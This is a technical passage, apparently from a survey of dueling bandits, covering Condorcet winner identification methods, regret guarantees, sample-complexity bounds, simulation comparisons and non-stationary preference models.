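In June 2026, Wang and Ding published a method that first identifies the winner and then uses it in whichever way the loss requires. It builds on a sequential test of two arms. After n duels, the test stops if the observed win rate differs from 1/2 by more than

√( log(2n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

The test allows an error probability of δ/(n(n + 1)) for its nth check. These allowances sum to δ over all possible checks, so the test works without a preset horizon. With δ = 0.1, it takes at least 18 duels, even if one arm wins them all.

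A knockout tournament applies this test to pairs of arms and advances the winners. The test's error allowance in round r is proportional to 1/r², so later tests are stricter. If the Condorcet winner takes part, only its own matches have to come out right, so the other arms can form cycles. Most matches happen in the early rounds, which keeps the expected number of duels proportional to K for fixed gaps and a fixed total error allowance.

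The tree arranges several tournaments around a starting arm. With eight arms, starting arm 1 meets arm 2, the winner meets the winner between arms 3 and 4, and the winner of that match meets the winner of a tournament among arms 5 to 8. If arm 6 is the Condorcet winner, it only has to win its own tournament and the final match. Larger tournaments get larger shares of the error allowance, which avoids an extra factor of log log K.

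The tree is not essential for linear growth in K, since an ordinary knockout tournament among all the arms has the same order of guarantee. In Wang and Ding's tests, the ordinary tournament also used fewer duels. The tree is useful because it can start from any current favourite, and the later stages build on this:

- For weak regret, the learner identifies a favourite with an error allowance of 1/4, then tests it against every other arm. Any arms that appear to beat it enter a new tournament with it. The learner repeats this with error allowances of 1/64, 1/256 and so on.
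- To name a winner as well, the learner sets the first error allowance to δ, announces the result and continues testing.
- For strong regret with a known horizon T, it uses an error allowance of 1/(T + 1) and then duels the chosen arm with itself.
- If T is unknown, it alternates identification with blocks of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and more self-duels. The error allowance for each block is one divided by its length, so a wrong choice adds at most 1 to the expected binary regret per block.

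The total binary weak regret is at most on the order of (K/Δmin²)·(log(1/Δmin) + 1), where Δmin is the smallest gap between any two arms. If the learner also names a winner, the expected weak regret and the expected time until it names the winner are both at most on the order of (K/Δmin²)·(log(1/Δmin) + log(1/δ) + 1). For strong regret, the leading term is (K/Δmin²)·log T.

These guarantees require that no pair ties, even among losing arms. A test between tied arms continues forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Near-ties also slow learning. In tests with 256 arms and a winner's gap of 0.3, lowering the gaps among the losing arms to 0.1 raised the average weak regret to 229,000, compared with 15,000 for WR-TINF. With those gaps at 0.05, the first identification stage did not finish within a million rounds in any of 100 runs.

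WR-TINF's regret depends on the winner's gaps instead. When those gaps were only 0.05 and the losing arms had gaps of 0.2, its regret was 468,000, compared with 48,000 for the tree-guided method.

A user who knows a lower limit g on the winner's gaps can avoid the problem by stopping every test after about log(4/δ)/(2g²) duels. For g = 0.3 and δ = 1/64, that is 31 duels. A test between two losing arms may give the wrong result, but this does no harm. With g set to the true value of 0.3, average weak regret stayed between 3,300 and 8,300 at every gap tested.

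### Comparing the guarantees

The table gives bounds on binary weak regret for 16 ordered arms whose best arm beats every other with probability 0.7, a gap of 0.2. In one case the gaps between the other arms are also 0.2, and in the other they are only 0.02. The bounds for WR-TINF and WR-EXP3-IX are for regret measured in gaps, so the table shows them divided by 0.2, the loss from any duel that doesn't include the best arm.

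| Method | Other gaps 0.2 | Other gaps 0.02 | Includes constants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner Stays, total order | 10,200 | 4.1 billion | Yes |
| Winner Stays, Condorcet winner only | 2,900 | 2.1 million | Yes |
| WR-TINF | 390 | 390 | No |
| WR-EXP3-IX | 26,000 | 26,000 | No |
| Tree-guided | 1,040 | 196,000 | No |
| Tree-guided, with g = 0.2 | 400 | 400 | No |

The rows without constants show how the bounds change with the gaps, but they don't show which method will have the least regret. The constants in the proof for WR-TINF add up to more than 1,600, so including them would raise its figure from 390 to more than 600,000.

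Wang and Ding's simulations give a different ranking. Wang and Ding also tested a 2025 method by Ma and colleagues that adds a stopping rule to Winner Stays. Once it stopped, they had its chosen arm duel random opponents for the remaining rounds. The table shows average binary weak regret for 256 arms and 50,000 rounds, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Losing arms in cycles | Total order, all gaps 0.3 |
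|---|---|---|
| Winner Stays | 18,100 ± 18,400 | 526 ± 472 |
| Ma and colleagues, continued | 4,000 ± 3,700 | 560 ± 360 |
| Tree-guided | 11,100 ± 200 | 19,000 ± 440 |

When the arms had a total order, Winner Stays had about 1/36 of the tree-guided method's regret, despite its weaker guarantee. The tree-guided method used about 19,700 duels in its first identification stage, and most of them did not include the best arm. Winner Stays keeps the best arm in play once that arm starts winning. When the preferences contained cycles, the tree-guided method's regret was much more predictable than that of either alternative, but its average regret was higher than the continued method's.

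### When to choose weak regret

Weak regret is the right measure if users lose nothing from seeing a second option, as with the restaurant app. Strong regret is more appropriate if a poor second option wastes their time or takes space from a better one.

For weak regret, Winner Stays is a good choice when the arms have a clear ranking. If cycles are likely and a reliable lower bound on the winner's gaps is known, the tree-guided method with capped tests is safer. WR-TINF works without such a bound, even when losing arms tie.

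A weak-regret method can perform poorly in applications where strong regret matters. Winner Stays and WR-EXP3-IX never duel an arm with itself, so their strong regret grows linearly with T. On the arXiv matrix, pairing ranker 1 with each of the others equally often would give a strong regret of 0.036 per round, or 36,000 over a million rounds, compared with a long-run lower bound of about 286. WR-TINF is less risky when it is unclear whether weak or strong regret is the right measure, because it increasingly duels its leading arm against itself and had fairly low strong regret in Saad and colleagues' 150-arm test.

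## Naming the winner with stated confidence and checking that one exists

Someone who has to install one ranker permanently, or publish which language model people prefer, needs a single answer and a limit δ on the chance that it is wrong. In this version of the problem, the learner runs duels until it has enough evidence, then names an arm and stops. It must name the Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − δ on every preference matrix that has one. The number of duels it uses is its sample complexity. Every duel adds one to that number, whichever arms are compared, so the learner has no reason to avoid a duel between two poor arms if the result is informative.

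### Direct and indirect proofs

A learner can prove directly that arm 1 is the Condorcet winner by showing that it beats every other arm. If the learner can assume that a winner exists, it can also prove this indirectly by showing that every other arm loses to at least one arm. None of those arms can then be the winner, so arm 1 must be.

Either proof needs K − 1 pairwise results, and each result requires on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² duels, where Δ is the gap between the two arms. A direct proof has to use the winner's gaps, while an indirect proof can use each losing arm's strongest opponent. The table shows the sum of 1/Δ² over the pairs in each proof and the number of duels needed by a learner that already knew which pairs to test and for how long. For these counts, the 5% error allowance is split evenly among the pairs, and each confidence interval has a half-width of half the gap.

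| Matrix | Direct: sum of 1/Δ² | Direct: duels | Indirect: sum of 1/Δ² | Indirect: duels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six arXiv rankers | 1,590 | 16,900 | 1,365 | 14,500 |
| Four arms, losers in a cycle | 300 | 2,900 | 19 | 180 |

On the arXiv data, the indirect proof needs only slightly fewer comparisons than the direct one, because only ranker 4 has an opponent that beats it more clearly than ranker 1 does. In the four-arm cycle, every losing arm has an opponent that beats it more clearly than the winner does, and the indirect proof needs one-sixteenth as many comparisons.

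*Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) proves that no learner can do much better than the indirect proof. Its lower bound on the expected number of duels depends on each losing arm's most informative opponent. One version of the bound is a quarter of the indirect sum times log(1/(4δ)), which is about 550 duels for the arXiv rankers at δ = 5%. The table's 14,500 is much higher, partly because it assumes fixed-length tests, and tests that can stop early need fewer duels.

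A real learner must first find those opponents, which takes further duels.

### Explore, then verify

Karnin (2016), in *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems*, separates finding a proof of the winner from checking it. The first phase explores with a moderate chance of error and produces a candidate and, for every other arm, an opponent that seems to beat that arm. The second phase tests only those K − 1 pairs, at the stricter error level δ. If a test fails, the learner starts again.

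The strict error allowance δ affects only the second phase, so checking takes most of the duels when δ is very small. Karnin shows that identifying the best arm is then essentially as easy as verifying it. In the four-arm cycle, lowering δ from 5% to one in a million adds about 400 duels to an indirect proof and about 6,500 to a direct one.

For moderate δ, the exploration phase matters more. Haddenhorst and colleagues tested the method on 100 random matrices with ten arms and gaps of at least 0.025, allowing a 5% chance of error. The method used 220,000 duels on average, with a standard error of 92,000. A simpler method, which keeps a champion and tests it against one new arm at a time, used 79,000, with a standard error of 6,500. Both methods named the right arm in every run. The first method's large standard error suggests that a few extremely long runs account for much of its average.

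### MidSearch

Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, look for a single opponent that is hard for many arms to beat. They treat the preference matrix as a game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column. If both pick the Condorcet winner, neither can gain by switching, because the winner's diagonal entry of 1/2 is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column.

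Their algorithm, MidSearch, keeps a list of candidate rows and a list of candidate columns. When it shortens the list of rows, it works as follows:

1. For each remaining column j, estimate a value between the median and the upper quartile of the remaining rows' chances of beating j. A random sample of rows is enough for this.
2. Choose the column with the lowest value. Most rows do badly against this opponent.
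3. Duel every remaining row against it, and drop the half with the lowest win rates.

It shortens the list of columns the same way, with the roles of rows and columns swapped. The winner survives because it has at least an even chance against any opponent, while at least half of the rows have clearly less than an even chance against the chosen opponent.

The number of duels in each step depends on the typical size of the winner's gaps, which is unknown in advance. MidSearch starts with a large guess for this size, finds a candidate, and verifies it. If the check fails, it halves the guess and repeats. The total number of duels is on the order of the direct sum times log(1/δ), with further logarithmic factors.

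Maiti and colleagues call this near-optimal, and it is for the task they set. Their definition requires that any arm the learner names really is a winner, even when the matrix might not have one, so an indirect proof is not valid. When a winner certainly exists, a learner can need far fewer duels.

In their own test matrix, for example, arm 1 beats arm 2 by 0.05 and every other arm by 0.1, while each arm from 2 onwards always beats all the arms after it. Arm 2 therefore has the highest average win rate, and a method that relies on average win rates would choose it over arm 1. With 32 arms, the direct sum is 3,400 and the indirect sum is 520. With about 170,000 duels per run, uniform sampling found the winner in 99 of 300 runs, while a pair of bandit learners using the Exp3-IX algorithm found it in 282.

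Maiti and colleagues then raised the number of arms to 1,024 and compared MidSearch with Tsallis-INF, the bandit algorithm behind Saha and Gaillard's two-learner method. As the gap between arms 1 and 2 shrank from 0.1 to 0.0125, MidSearch's accuracy stayed close to perfect while that of Tsallis-INF fell. The tested version of MidSearch used a fixed number of duels and more aggressive subroutines than the one in the proof.

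### Scores from strong and weak opponents

The 2026 paper by Saad and colleagues gives a method, FC-CWI, that can use either kind of proof without knowing beforehand which needs fewer duels. The method assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. It works in stages, each allowing T duels for scoring and up to T more for a final check. If a stage ends without a proof, T doubles.

Within a stage, the method repeatedly scores the remaining arms and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. With 64 arms, 20 rounds leave a single survivor. Every remaining arm gets an equal share of the round's duels, which the method spends in three ways:

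- A quarter goes to a search for a strong opponent. The search covers all K arms, including those that the method has already dropped.
- Another quarter goes to new duels with the opponent it found. These give an estimate of the arm's gap against that opponent. Reusing the duels from the search would make the opponent look stronger than it is, because the search favours opponents with lucky results.
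- The remaining half goes to duels with the other remaining arms. From these, the method estimates a value between the 12.5th and 25th percentiles of the arm's gaps, which is the weak-opponent score.

The strong-opponent score is the second estimate, or zero if that estimate is positive. The arm's total score is the sum of the strong and weak scores.

In the four-arm cycle, no opponent beats arm 1, so its strong score should be about 0 and its weak score about 0.1. Each of the other arms loses to one opponent by 0.4. With so few arms, the percentile range also selects each losing arm's worst gap, so each has a total of about −0.8. The method can therefore identify the losing arms long before it has measured arm 1's small gaps accurately.

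When strong opponents are rare or hard to find, the weak score keeps the winner out of the bottom eighth, because complementarity ensures that enough other arms have lower weak scores to fill it.

A stage can end with either of two certificates, and the method stops as soon as it obtains one:

- The elimination certificate is an indirect proof. In every round, even the best of the dropped arms must have a score clearly below zero.
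- The direct certificate tests whether the survivor beats every other arm at level δ.

### The price of finding strong opponents

An indirect proof can use a slightly weaker opponent of each arm instead of the strongest one, and such an opponent may be much easier to find if there are many like it. Let g(i,s) be the margin by which arm i's s-th strongest opponent beats it. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of comparisons then has two parts.

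- Certification: Σ log(1/δ)/g(i,s)²
- Exploration: Σ K/(s·g(i,s)²) + log(1/δ)·max K/(s·g(i,s)²)

The sums and the maximum run over the losing arms, and s can differ from arm to arm. The exploration sum arises because, if s of the K arms beat arm i by at least g, the learner has to try about K/s opponents before it finds one of them, and needs about 1/g² duels to recognise it.

Saad and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, FC-CWI uses no more comparisons than the direct approach or the best combination of certification and exploration, whichever needs fewer. This bound again omits constants and logarithmic factors, including a sixth power of a logarithm.

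Suppose the winner beats each of 99 other arms by 0.05. Each of those 99 also loses by 0.3 to one other losing arm in one case, and to ten in the other. All remaining pairs are evenly matched. The table gives the number of comparisons needed in each case, leaving out constants and extra logarithmic factors.

| | δ = 5% | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Direct proof | 119,000 | 547,000 |
| Indirect proof, one strong opponent per arm | 117,000 | 141,000 |
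| Indirect proof, ten strong opponents per arm | 15,000 | 28,000 |

With δ = 5% and a single strong opponent per arm, finding those opponents takes nearly as many comparisons as the indirect proof saves. The indirect proof becomes worthwhile if arms have more strong opponents or if the user wants much higher confidence.

No other method can avoid the search in general. Starting from any matrix with a Condorcet winner and no ties, Saad and colleagues rearrange the sizes of each losing arm's negative gaps among the opponents that beat it, without changing who beats whom. For at least one arrangement, any method with error probability at most δ needs about as many duels as the exploration formula gives, with probability at least δ. This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, although a method may need fewer duels on a particular arrangement.

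The results of all pairings stay the same, so a total order remains a total order. Knowing that the arms have a ranking therefore does not eliminate the comparisons needed for the search. Strong transitivity does eliminate them, because it makes the winner every other arm's strongest opponent. The direct and indirect sums are then equal, and there is no benefit in looking for another opponent.

### Average cost and unlucky runs

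The exploration term with the maximum accounts for unlucky runs. Suppose a search for a strong opponent succeeds half the time and the learner repeats it until it succeeds. The learner needs two searches on average, but about 6% of runs need five or more, and about one in a million needs more than 20. A limit that holds in all but a fraction δ of runs must therefore allow for about log(1/δ) repeats, but the average has no such factor. The formula has a maximum instead of a sum because many arms are very unlikely to all need so many repeats in the same run.

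Someone who runs hundreds of these identifications and pays for every duel cares most about the average number of duels per run, while someone with a single deadline cares more about a limit that a run will almost certainly not exceed. FC-CWI guarantees a limit that holds in all but a fraction δ of runs. Those remaining runs could be very long, so the guarantee does not bound the average. The tree-guided method does bound the average, but only if no two arms tie or the user knows a lower bound on the winner's gaps.

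### Simulations with up to 900 arms

Saad and colleagues compared FC-CWI with MidSearch and Karnin's method on matrices where most pairs of losing arms tied and the rest had gaps of a fixed size. They allowed a 10% chance of error.

In tests with 64 arms, 30% of the pairs of losing arms had nonzero gaps, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.45 across tests. FC-CWI used fewer duels than MidSearch. Karnin's method improved as the gaps grew and could compete with FC-CWI at this size. In tests with 100 to 900 arms, the number of duels rose much faster for Karnin's method than for FC-CWI, which had the slowest growth of the three.

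The larger tests provide little evidence about the value of duels between losing arms. The winner's gaps were at least 0.3 and the losers' nonzero gaps were 0.4, so a duel against a strong losing arm provided at most about 1.8 times as much evidence as a duel against the winner.

In a separate, more informative test with 128 arms, the winner's gaps were at least 0.05, and the nonzero gaps among the losing arms were 0.3. The researchers used the test's preference matrix to choose one numerical constant for each method, because the constants in the proofs are too conservative in practice. All three methods found the winner in all ten runs.

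| Method | Median number of duels |
|---|---|
| FC-CWI | 1.95 million |
| Karnin's method | 4.00 million |
| MidSearch | 8.42 million |

MidSearch also made no errors with a smaller constant, which reduced its median to about 6.1 million.

A proof alone needs far fewer duels than these. By the fixed-length standard above, someone who already knew the winner could confirm it directly with at most 800,000 duels, and someone who knew a strong opponent for every losing arm could complete the indirect proof with about 22,000. FC-CWI therefore uses nearly all of its duels for the search and its safety margins.

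FC-CWI also did well when duels between losing arms had no special value. With 200 arms that followed a Bradley-Terry model, where the winner is every other arm's strongest opponent, FC-CWI used about 840,000 duels on average at one level of difficulty. MidSearch used about 5.3 million and reached the limit of 7 million in one of five runs. Some of FC-CWI's advantage must therefore come from using its duels more efficiently in practice.

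### How a method can name a false winner

An indirect proof fails if no winner exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Every arm loses to another by 1/6, so FC-CWI gives whichever arm it drops first a score of about −1/3. The loser between the remaining two also scores about −1/3. Both scores are clearly negative, so the elimination certificate succeeds and the method names the remaining arm as the winner. The output does not show that the arm dropped first beats it.

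A knockout tournament has the same weakness, because it always ends with one undefeated arm, whether or not a Condorcet winner exists. In practice, some sets of arms have no Condorcet winner, such as the 136 search rankers under informational users.

Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021) address the problem in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits*. "Testification" combines testing and identification. The learner may answer either with the name of an arm or with "no Condorcet winner". There are two error allowances:

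- If a winner exists, the learner must name it with probability at least 1 − α.
- If none exists, it must report that with probability at least 1 − β.

Checking that a winner exists makes the task harder. If arm 1 in the four-arm cycle narrowly lost to arm 2, there would be no winner, and only duels between these two arms can rule this out. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that the expected number of duels on a matrix with a winner is at least on the order of the direct sum times log(1/max(α, β)). The relevant sum for the cycle is therefore 300 again, rather than 19.

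### A sequential test for one pair

Haddenhorst and colleagues assume that every gap in the matrix, including those between losing arms, is larger than some known value h. This allows a very simple test for each pair. The learner duels the two arms until one leads the other by more than

M = ⌈ log((1 − γ′)/γ′) / log((1/2 + h)/(1/2 − h)) ⌉

wins, where γ′ is the error allowance for that pair and the brackets mean rounding up. The arm in the lead wins the test.

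With six arms, h = 0.05 and α = β = 5%, M is 24, so the test ends as soon as one arm is 25 wins ahead. The table shows how the test performs for different true gaps.

| True gap | Average number of duels | Chance of the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 63 | below one in a billion |
| 0.05 | 247 | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 578 | 27% |
| 0 | 625 | either arm wins with probability 1/2 |

A fixed-length test based on Hoeffding's inequality would need 958 duels to give the same guarantee at a gap of 0.05. The sequential test takes about a quarter as many on average and is much shorter when the gap is large. The last two rows violate the assumption, so the test still ends but its result is unreliable, and the user gets no warning.

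### Why some pairs need no test

Picture each arm as a point, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every completed test. The learner can give an answer as soon as one of two patterns appears:

- One arm has arrows to all the others. It is the Condorcet winner, whatever the remaining tests would show.
- Every arm has at least one arrow pointing at it. No Condorcet winner exists.

The first pattern requires K − 1 arrows, and the second requires K, one for each arm. Because an answer never depends on more than K arrows, the learner can divide its error allowance by about K instead of by the number of pairs. The exact value is γ′ = min(α/K, β/(K − 1)).

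The order of the tests determines how soon a pattern appears. If every test were certain to be right, the best strategy would need to test at most 2K − ⌊log₂ K⌋ − 2 pairs, where the brackets mean rounding down. One way to achieve this is to run a balanced knockout tournament, which takes K − 1 tests, and then test the undefeated arm against the opponents it has not yet faced. With 64 arms, that is at most 120 of the 2,016 pairs.

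Haddenhorst and colleagues' algorithm, Noisy Tournament Sampling, follows such a strategy but replaces each certain result with the sequential test. It adds an arrow after each test and stops when either pattern appears. When both error allowances equal γ, it uses at most on the order of K·log K·log(1/γ)/h² duels in expectation. Every method needs at least on the order of K·log(1/γ)/h² in the worst case, so the bounds differ by a factor of log K.

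A simpler approach is to run an ordinary identification method and then check the arm it returns. In the worst case, this takes nearly the same number of duels. But if there is no winner, the learner may run the final check even though earlier duels have shown that every arm loses to another.

### Tests of Noisy Tournament Sampling

Haddenhorst and colleagues compared Noisy Tournament Sampling with this simpler approach on 25,000 random five-arm matrices whose gaps were all above 0.05. They deliberately set h too high for both methods, using values such as 0.2 and 0.3, which shortens the tests but makes errors more likely. Noisy Tournament Sampling gave the right answer more often for the same number of duels.

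Success rates in this experiment can be misleading because, with five arms and coin-flip preferences, a program that always answered "none" would be right 69% of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison separately for matrices with and without a winner. Noisy Tournament Sampling did better in both cases.

The arrows can also come from the duels of a regret-minimising algorithm, which a user can check for the pattern that rules out a Condorcet winner. Haddenhorst and colleagues tested this on a 13-arm matrix with no Condorcet winner, measuring regret by Copeland scores. The regret of Relative Upper Confidence Bound grew linearly. A combined method started with that algorithm and switched to Double Thompson Sampling once the arrows had ruled out a Condorcet winner. Its regret exceeded that of Double Thompson Sampling alone by only about a constant.

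For the monitor to reach an answer eventually, the other algorithm must keep dueling every pair. If it does not, the researchers suggest replacing its choice in round t, with probability 1/t, by a random pair. This adds only about 14 random duels over a million rounds, so it hardly affects regret, but the monitor could take an extremely long time to settle a pair that the other algorithm does not choose. A user who needs an answer soon has to run more duels for the check.

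### When gaps may be zero

The arXiv matrix does not meet Noisy Tournament Sampling's condition for any h, because rankers 4 and 6 tie. But ranker 1 beats both, so an arbitrary arrow between them cannot change the answer. FC-CWI also allows ties between losing arms.

A tie at the top is more serious. If A and B tie and clearly beat every other arm, Noisy Tournament Sampling would almost always name one of them as the Condorcet winner, because the coin-flip result between them gives one an arrow to every other arm. FC-CWI's guarantee doesn't cover this matrix, because it assumes a winner with a positive gap over every other arm.

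No method can be guaranteed both to finish on every matrix and to distinguish a very narrow winner from a tie. A test that often stopped when the arms were exactly even would also often give the wrong answer for a win probability of 0.500001 or 0.499999, because the results would look almost the same as those of an even match.

Even when the gap is certain to be positive, a learner that does not know its size needs slightly more duels than one that does. Wang and Ding cite a theorem by Farrell showing that any test with a fixed error probability needs on the order of log log(1/Δ)/Δ² duels for some arbitrarily small gaps Δ. The extra factor, log log(1/Δ), is only about 1.5 for a gap of 0.01 and 2.6 for a gap of one in a million, so the factor 1/Δ² matters far more.

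A user who does not care about such small differences can instead ask for any arm that loses to the winner by no more than a chosen tolerance ε. According to Saad and colleagues, earlier methods that assume the arms can be ranked find such an arm using on the order of K·log(K/δ)/ε² duels, however close the top two arms are.

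## When preferences change over time

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* gives two examples of how preferences change. Musical taste can drift with the seasons, and preferences can shift overnight when a second person starts using a shared account. In either case, the preference matrix that a learner has estimated from thousands of duels is no longer correct.

### Two assumptions in one

Most of the methods so far assume that the results for each pair are independent and that their probabilities stay fixed. Each assumption supports a different step.

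- Stationarity, a fixed matrix, lets the learner pool old duels with new ones. If A beats B with probability 0.6 for 1,000 duels and with probability 0.4 from then on, A stays ahead in the pooled record for about another 1,000 duels.
- Independence lets confidence intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose duels arrive in sessions of ten, and any two results from the same session have a correlation of 0.2. The observed win rate then has 2.8 times the variance that the usual formula assumes, so the learner needs 2.8 times as many duels for the same precision.

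If only independence fails, the estimate is still right on average, but the learner is too confident in it. If stationarity fails, the estimate itself can be wrong. Research on changing preferences mostly drops the stationarity assumption and keeps independence.

### How a discarded arm's rise goes unnoticed

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, and a learner that explores first and then commits has dropped B and committed to A. In round 10,000 the preference reverses, and B now beats A with probability 0.7. The learner keeps dueling A with itself, so its data can't reveal the change. By round 100,000 it has accumulated 0.2 × 90,000 = 18,000 in regret since the change.

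Relative Upper Confidence Bound retests rejected arms, but less and less often. With these probabilities, each time A wins a test, the next test comes after the round number has grown by about 37%. A reversal in round 10,000 may therefore go untested until about round 13,700, and one in round 1,000,000 until about round 1,370,000.

A duel gives only one noisy bit about the two arms in it, and more informative feedback makes the problem much easier. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers an assistant whose user corrects it after a mistake, so one error reveals the right action. If the user's preferences switch a limited number of times, an assistant that updates after each error makes mistakes in proportion to the number of switches, while one that ignores the corrections makes mistakes in proportion to T.

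### Dynamic regret

When the preference matrix changes over time, comparing the learner with a single fixed arm can be meaningless. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with two arms in which arm 1 always wins in the first half of the run and arm 2 always wins in the second half. A learner that always duels arm 1 with itself has no total regret relative to either arm, because arm 2's losses in the first half cancel its wins in the second.

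Dynamic regret instead uses the Condorcet winner of each round's own matrix. If w(t) is that winner and the learner shows arms i(t) and j(t), the dynamic regret is

Σ(t = 1 to T) [ Δt(w(t), i(t)) + Δt(w(t), j(t)) ] / 2,

where Δt is the gap in round t. In the example, it is T/4.

No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences may change without limit. If a coin toss decides in every round which of the two arms always wins, any choice of pair loses 1/4 per round on average. Every guarantee therefore depends on how much the preferences change, and there are several ways to measure that:

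- The number of matrix changes counts every round whose matrix differs from the previous one.
- The number of winner changes counts only the rounds in which a different arm becomes the Condorcet winner.
- Total variation adds up the largest change in any entry from each round to the next.
- Winner variation does the same, but only for the entries in the current winner's row.
- The number of significant shifts counts only changes that leave no arm safe to keep using.

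For the last measure, an arm has significant regret if its gaps to the changing winner add up to at least √(K·n) over some interval of length n. A good learner might lose roughly that much over n rounds even with fixed preferences. A significant shift occurs once every arm has had significant regret since the last shift.

The table applies these measures to four runs of a million rounds.

| Run | Matrix changes | Winner changes | Total variation | Winner variation | Significant shifts |
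|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 beats arms 2 and 3 with 0.55; arms 2 and 3 take turns always beating each other | 999,999 | 0 | 999,999 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm 1 always beats arm 2, then always loses from halfway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p(1,2) falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 | 999,999 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| p(1,2) alternates between 0.501 and 0.499 | 999,999 | 999,999 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The first and last runs should be easy, since a learner could use arm 1 throughout and lose little or nothing. Both are rated as easy only when difficulty is measured by the number of significant shifts.

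### Guarantees when the amount of change is known

Saha and Gupta (2021) proved the first guarantees of this kind in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*. Their algorithm, DEX3.S, runs two bandit learners against each other, and each learner gives more weight to arms that win. After every round, the algorithm adds a small share of the total weight to each arm. Without that addition, an arm that had lost for 100,000 rounds might have so little weight that it would need about as many rounds to recover.

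Apart from logarithmic factors, dynamic regret is on the order of

- √(S·K·T) if the preferences consist of S constant stretches and the user knows S
- S·√(K·T) if the user does not know S
- V^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) if the user knows the total variation V, which must not be too close to zero.

A learner would achieve the first rate by starting over at every change. Each stretch lasts T/S rounds and adds about √(K·T/S) regret, so the total over S stretches is about √(S·K·T).

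The third rate comes from balancing noise against outdated data. If the changes are spread evenly, entries move by up to V/T per round. An average over the last n rounds has an error of about 1/√n from noise and about n·V/T from old data. These errors are equal when n = (T/V)^(2/3), which makes each about (V/T)^(1/3). Over T rounds, that adds up to V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

Saha and Gupta also prove lower bounds that match the first and third rates. In their hard case, a randomly chosen arm beats all the others by a small margin in each stretch, so the learner has to find the best arm again every time. The advantage over simpler methods was modest in their simulations. For long runs with ten stretches, DEX3.S had slightly lower regret than the same method without weight sharing.

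### ANACONDA and its replays

Few users know in advance how often preferences will change. Kleine Buening and Saha removed this requirement with the ANACONDA algorithm, which works in episodes:

1. Start with every arm on a list of good arms.
2. Duel random pairs of active arms, and drop an arm from the list once another has built up a large enough lead over it during any interval.
3. At random times, start a replay, which makes all arms active again for a limited number of rounds.
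4. When no good arms remain, begin a new episode.

If B becomes the winner after the learner has dropped it, a replay brings B back into play, and B's wins then remove the arms that have become bad. The method uses replay lengths of 2, 4, 8 and so on. In round s of an episode, a replay of length m starts with probability 1/√(m·s). At round 10,000, this is about 1 in 400 for a replay of 16 rounds and 1 in 3,200 for one of 1,024 rounds, so short replays are much more common than long ones.

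Dynamic regret is on the order of K·√(S·T), where S is now the number of times the winner changes. The growth with S and T is the best possible, but the factor K is probably too large, because the method has to estimate the results for all pairs.

The proof also contains a factor of (log T)³, which is about 2,600 for a million rounds. With ten arms and five winner changes, the full bound is about 65 million even if its unspecified constant is 1, but no learner can lose more than 500,000. The bound doesn't fall below the maximum possible loss until about a trillion rounds. For shorter runs, only simulations can show whether the method works well.

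### A safe arm that no learner can find

Ordinary bandit methods can track significant shifts without knowing how many there will be. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) proved that dueling bandit methods cannot do so in general, even if every round has a Condorcet winner. Their proof uses two matrices with a parameter ε smaller than 1/√T.

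| Matrix P⁺ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε | 1 |
| Arm 2 | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε |
| Arm 3 | 0 | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |

| Matrix P⁻ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε | 0 |
| Arm 2 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε |
| Arm 3 | 1 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 |

Arm 1 is the winner in P⁺ and arm 3 in P⁻. A fair coin decides in each round which matrix applies, and the learner does not see the coin. Arm 2 is always within ε of the winner, so it is safe throughout and there are no significant shifts. With ε = 0.0005, a learner that used only arm 2 would lose 500 in a million rounds. The proof shows that a learner cannot discover this:

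1. Every duel is a fair coin flip. Arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 1/2 + ε in half of the rounds and 1/2 − ε in the other half, which averages 1/2. Arm 1 beats arm 3 with probability 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2. The same is true of arms 2 and 3.
2. Arms 1 and 3 are each the winner half the time and trail the winner by 1/2 the other half, so their average gap is 1/4. A round's loss is the average over its two places, so each appearance of arm 1 or 3 adds 1/8 to the expected regret.
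3. Let n1, n2 and n3 be the expected number of places that each arm fills. They sum to 2T, and the expected regret is at least (n1 + n3)/8.
4. Now swap the labels of arms 2 and 3, so that arm 3 is the safe one. Every duel is still a fair coin flip, so the learner chooses exactly as before on average. Its expected regret is now at least (n1 + n2)/8.
5. The two regrets add up to at least (2T + n1)/8, which is at least T/4. One of them must therefore be at least T/8.
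6. This is an average over the coin tosses, so at least one particular sequence of matrices leads to a regret of T/8 or more.

For a million rounds, that is 125,000. The published proof omits the factor of 1/2 for averaging the two places, but its conclusion is correct. Adding a third environment, with arm 1 as the safe arm, raises the lower bound to T/6. Apart from terms in ε, this equals the loss from choosing arms at random, so no learner can do better than random choice in the worst case.

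A learner that observed rewards could have identified arm 2 as the safe arm. If each arm's reward were 1 minus its gap to the winner, arm 2 would average nearly 1 and the others 0.75. In duels, arm 1's large wins over arm 3 cancel its large losses to it, and arm 2 never does noticeably better than either.

The result is consistent with ANACONDA's guarantee. The winner changes in about half of the rounds here, so √(S·T) is proportional to T.

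### Why two conditions together help

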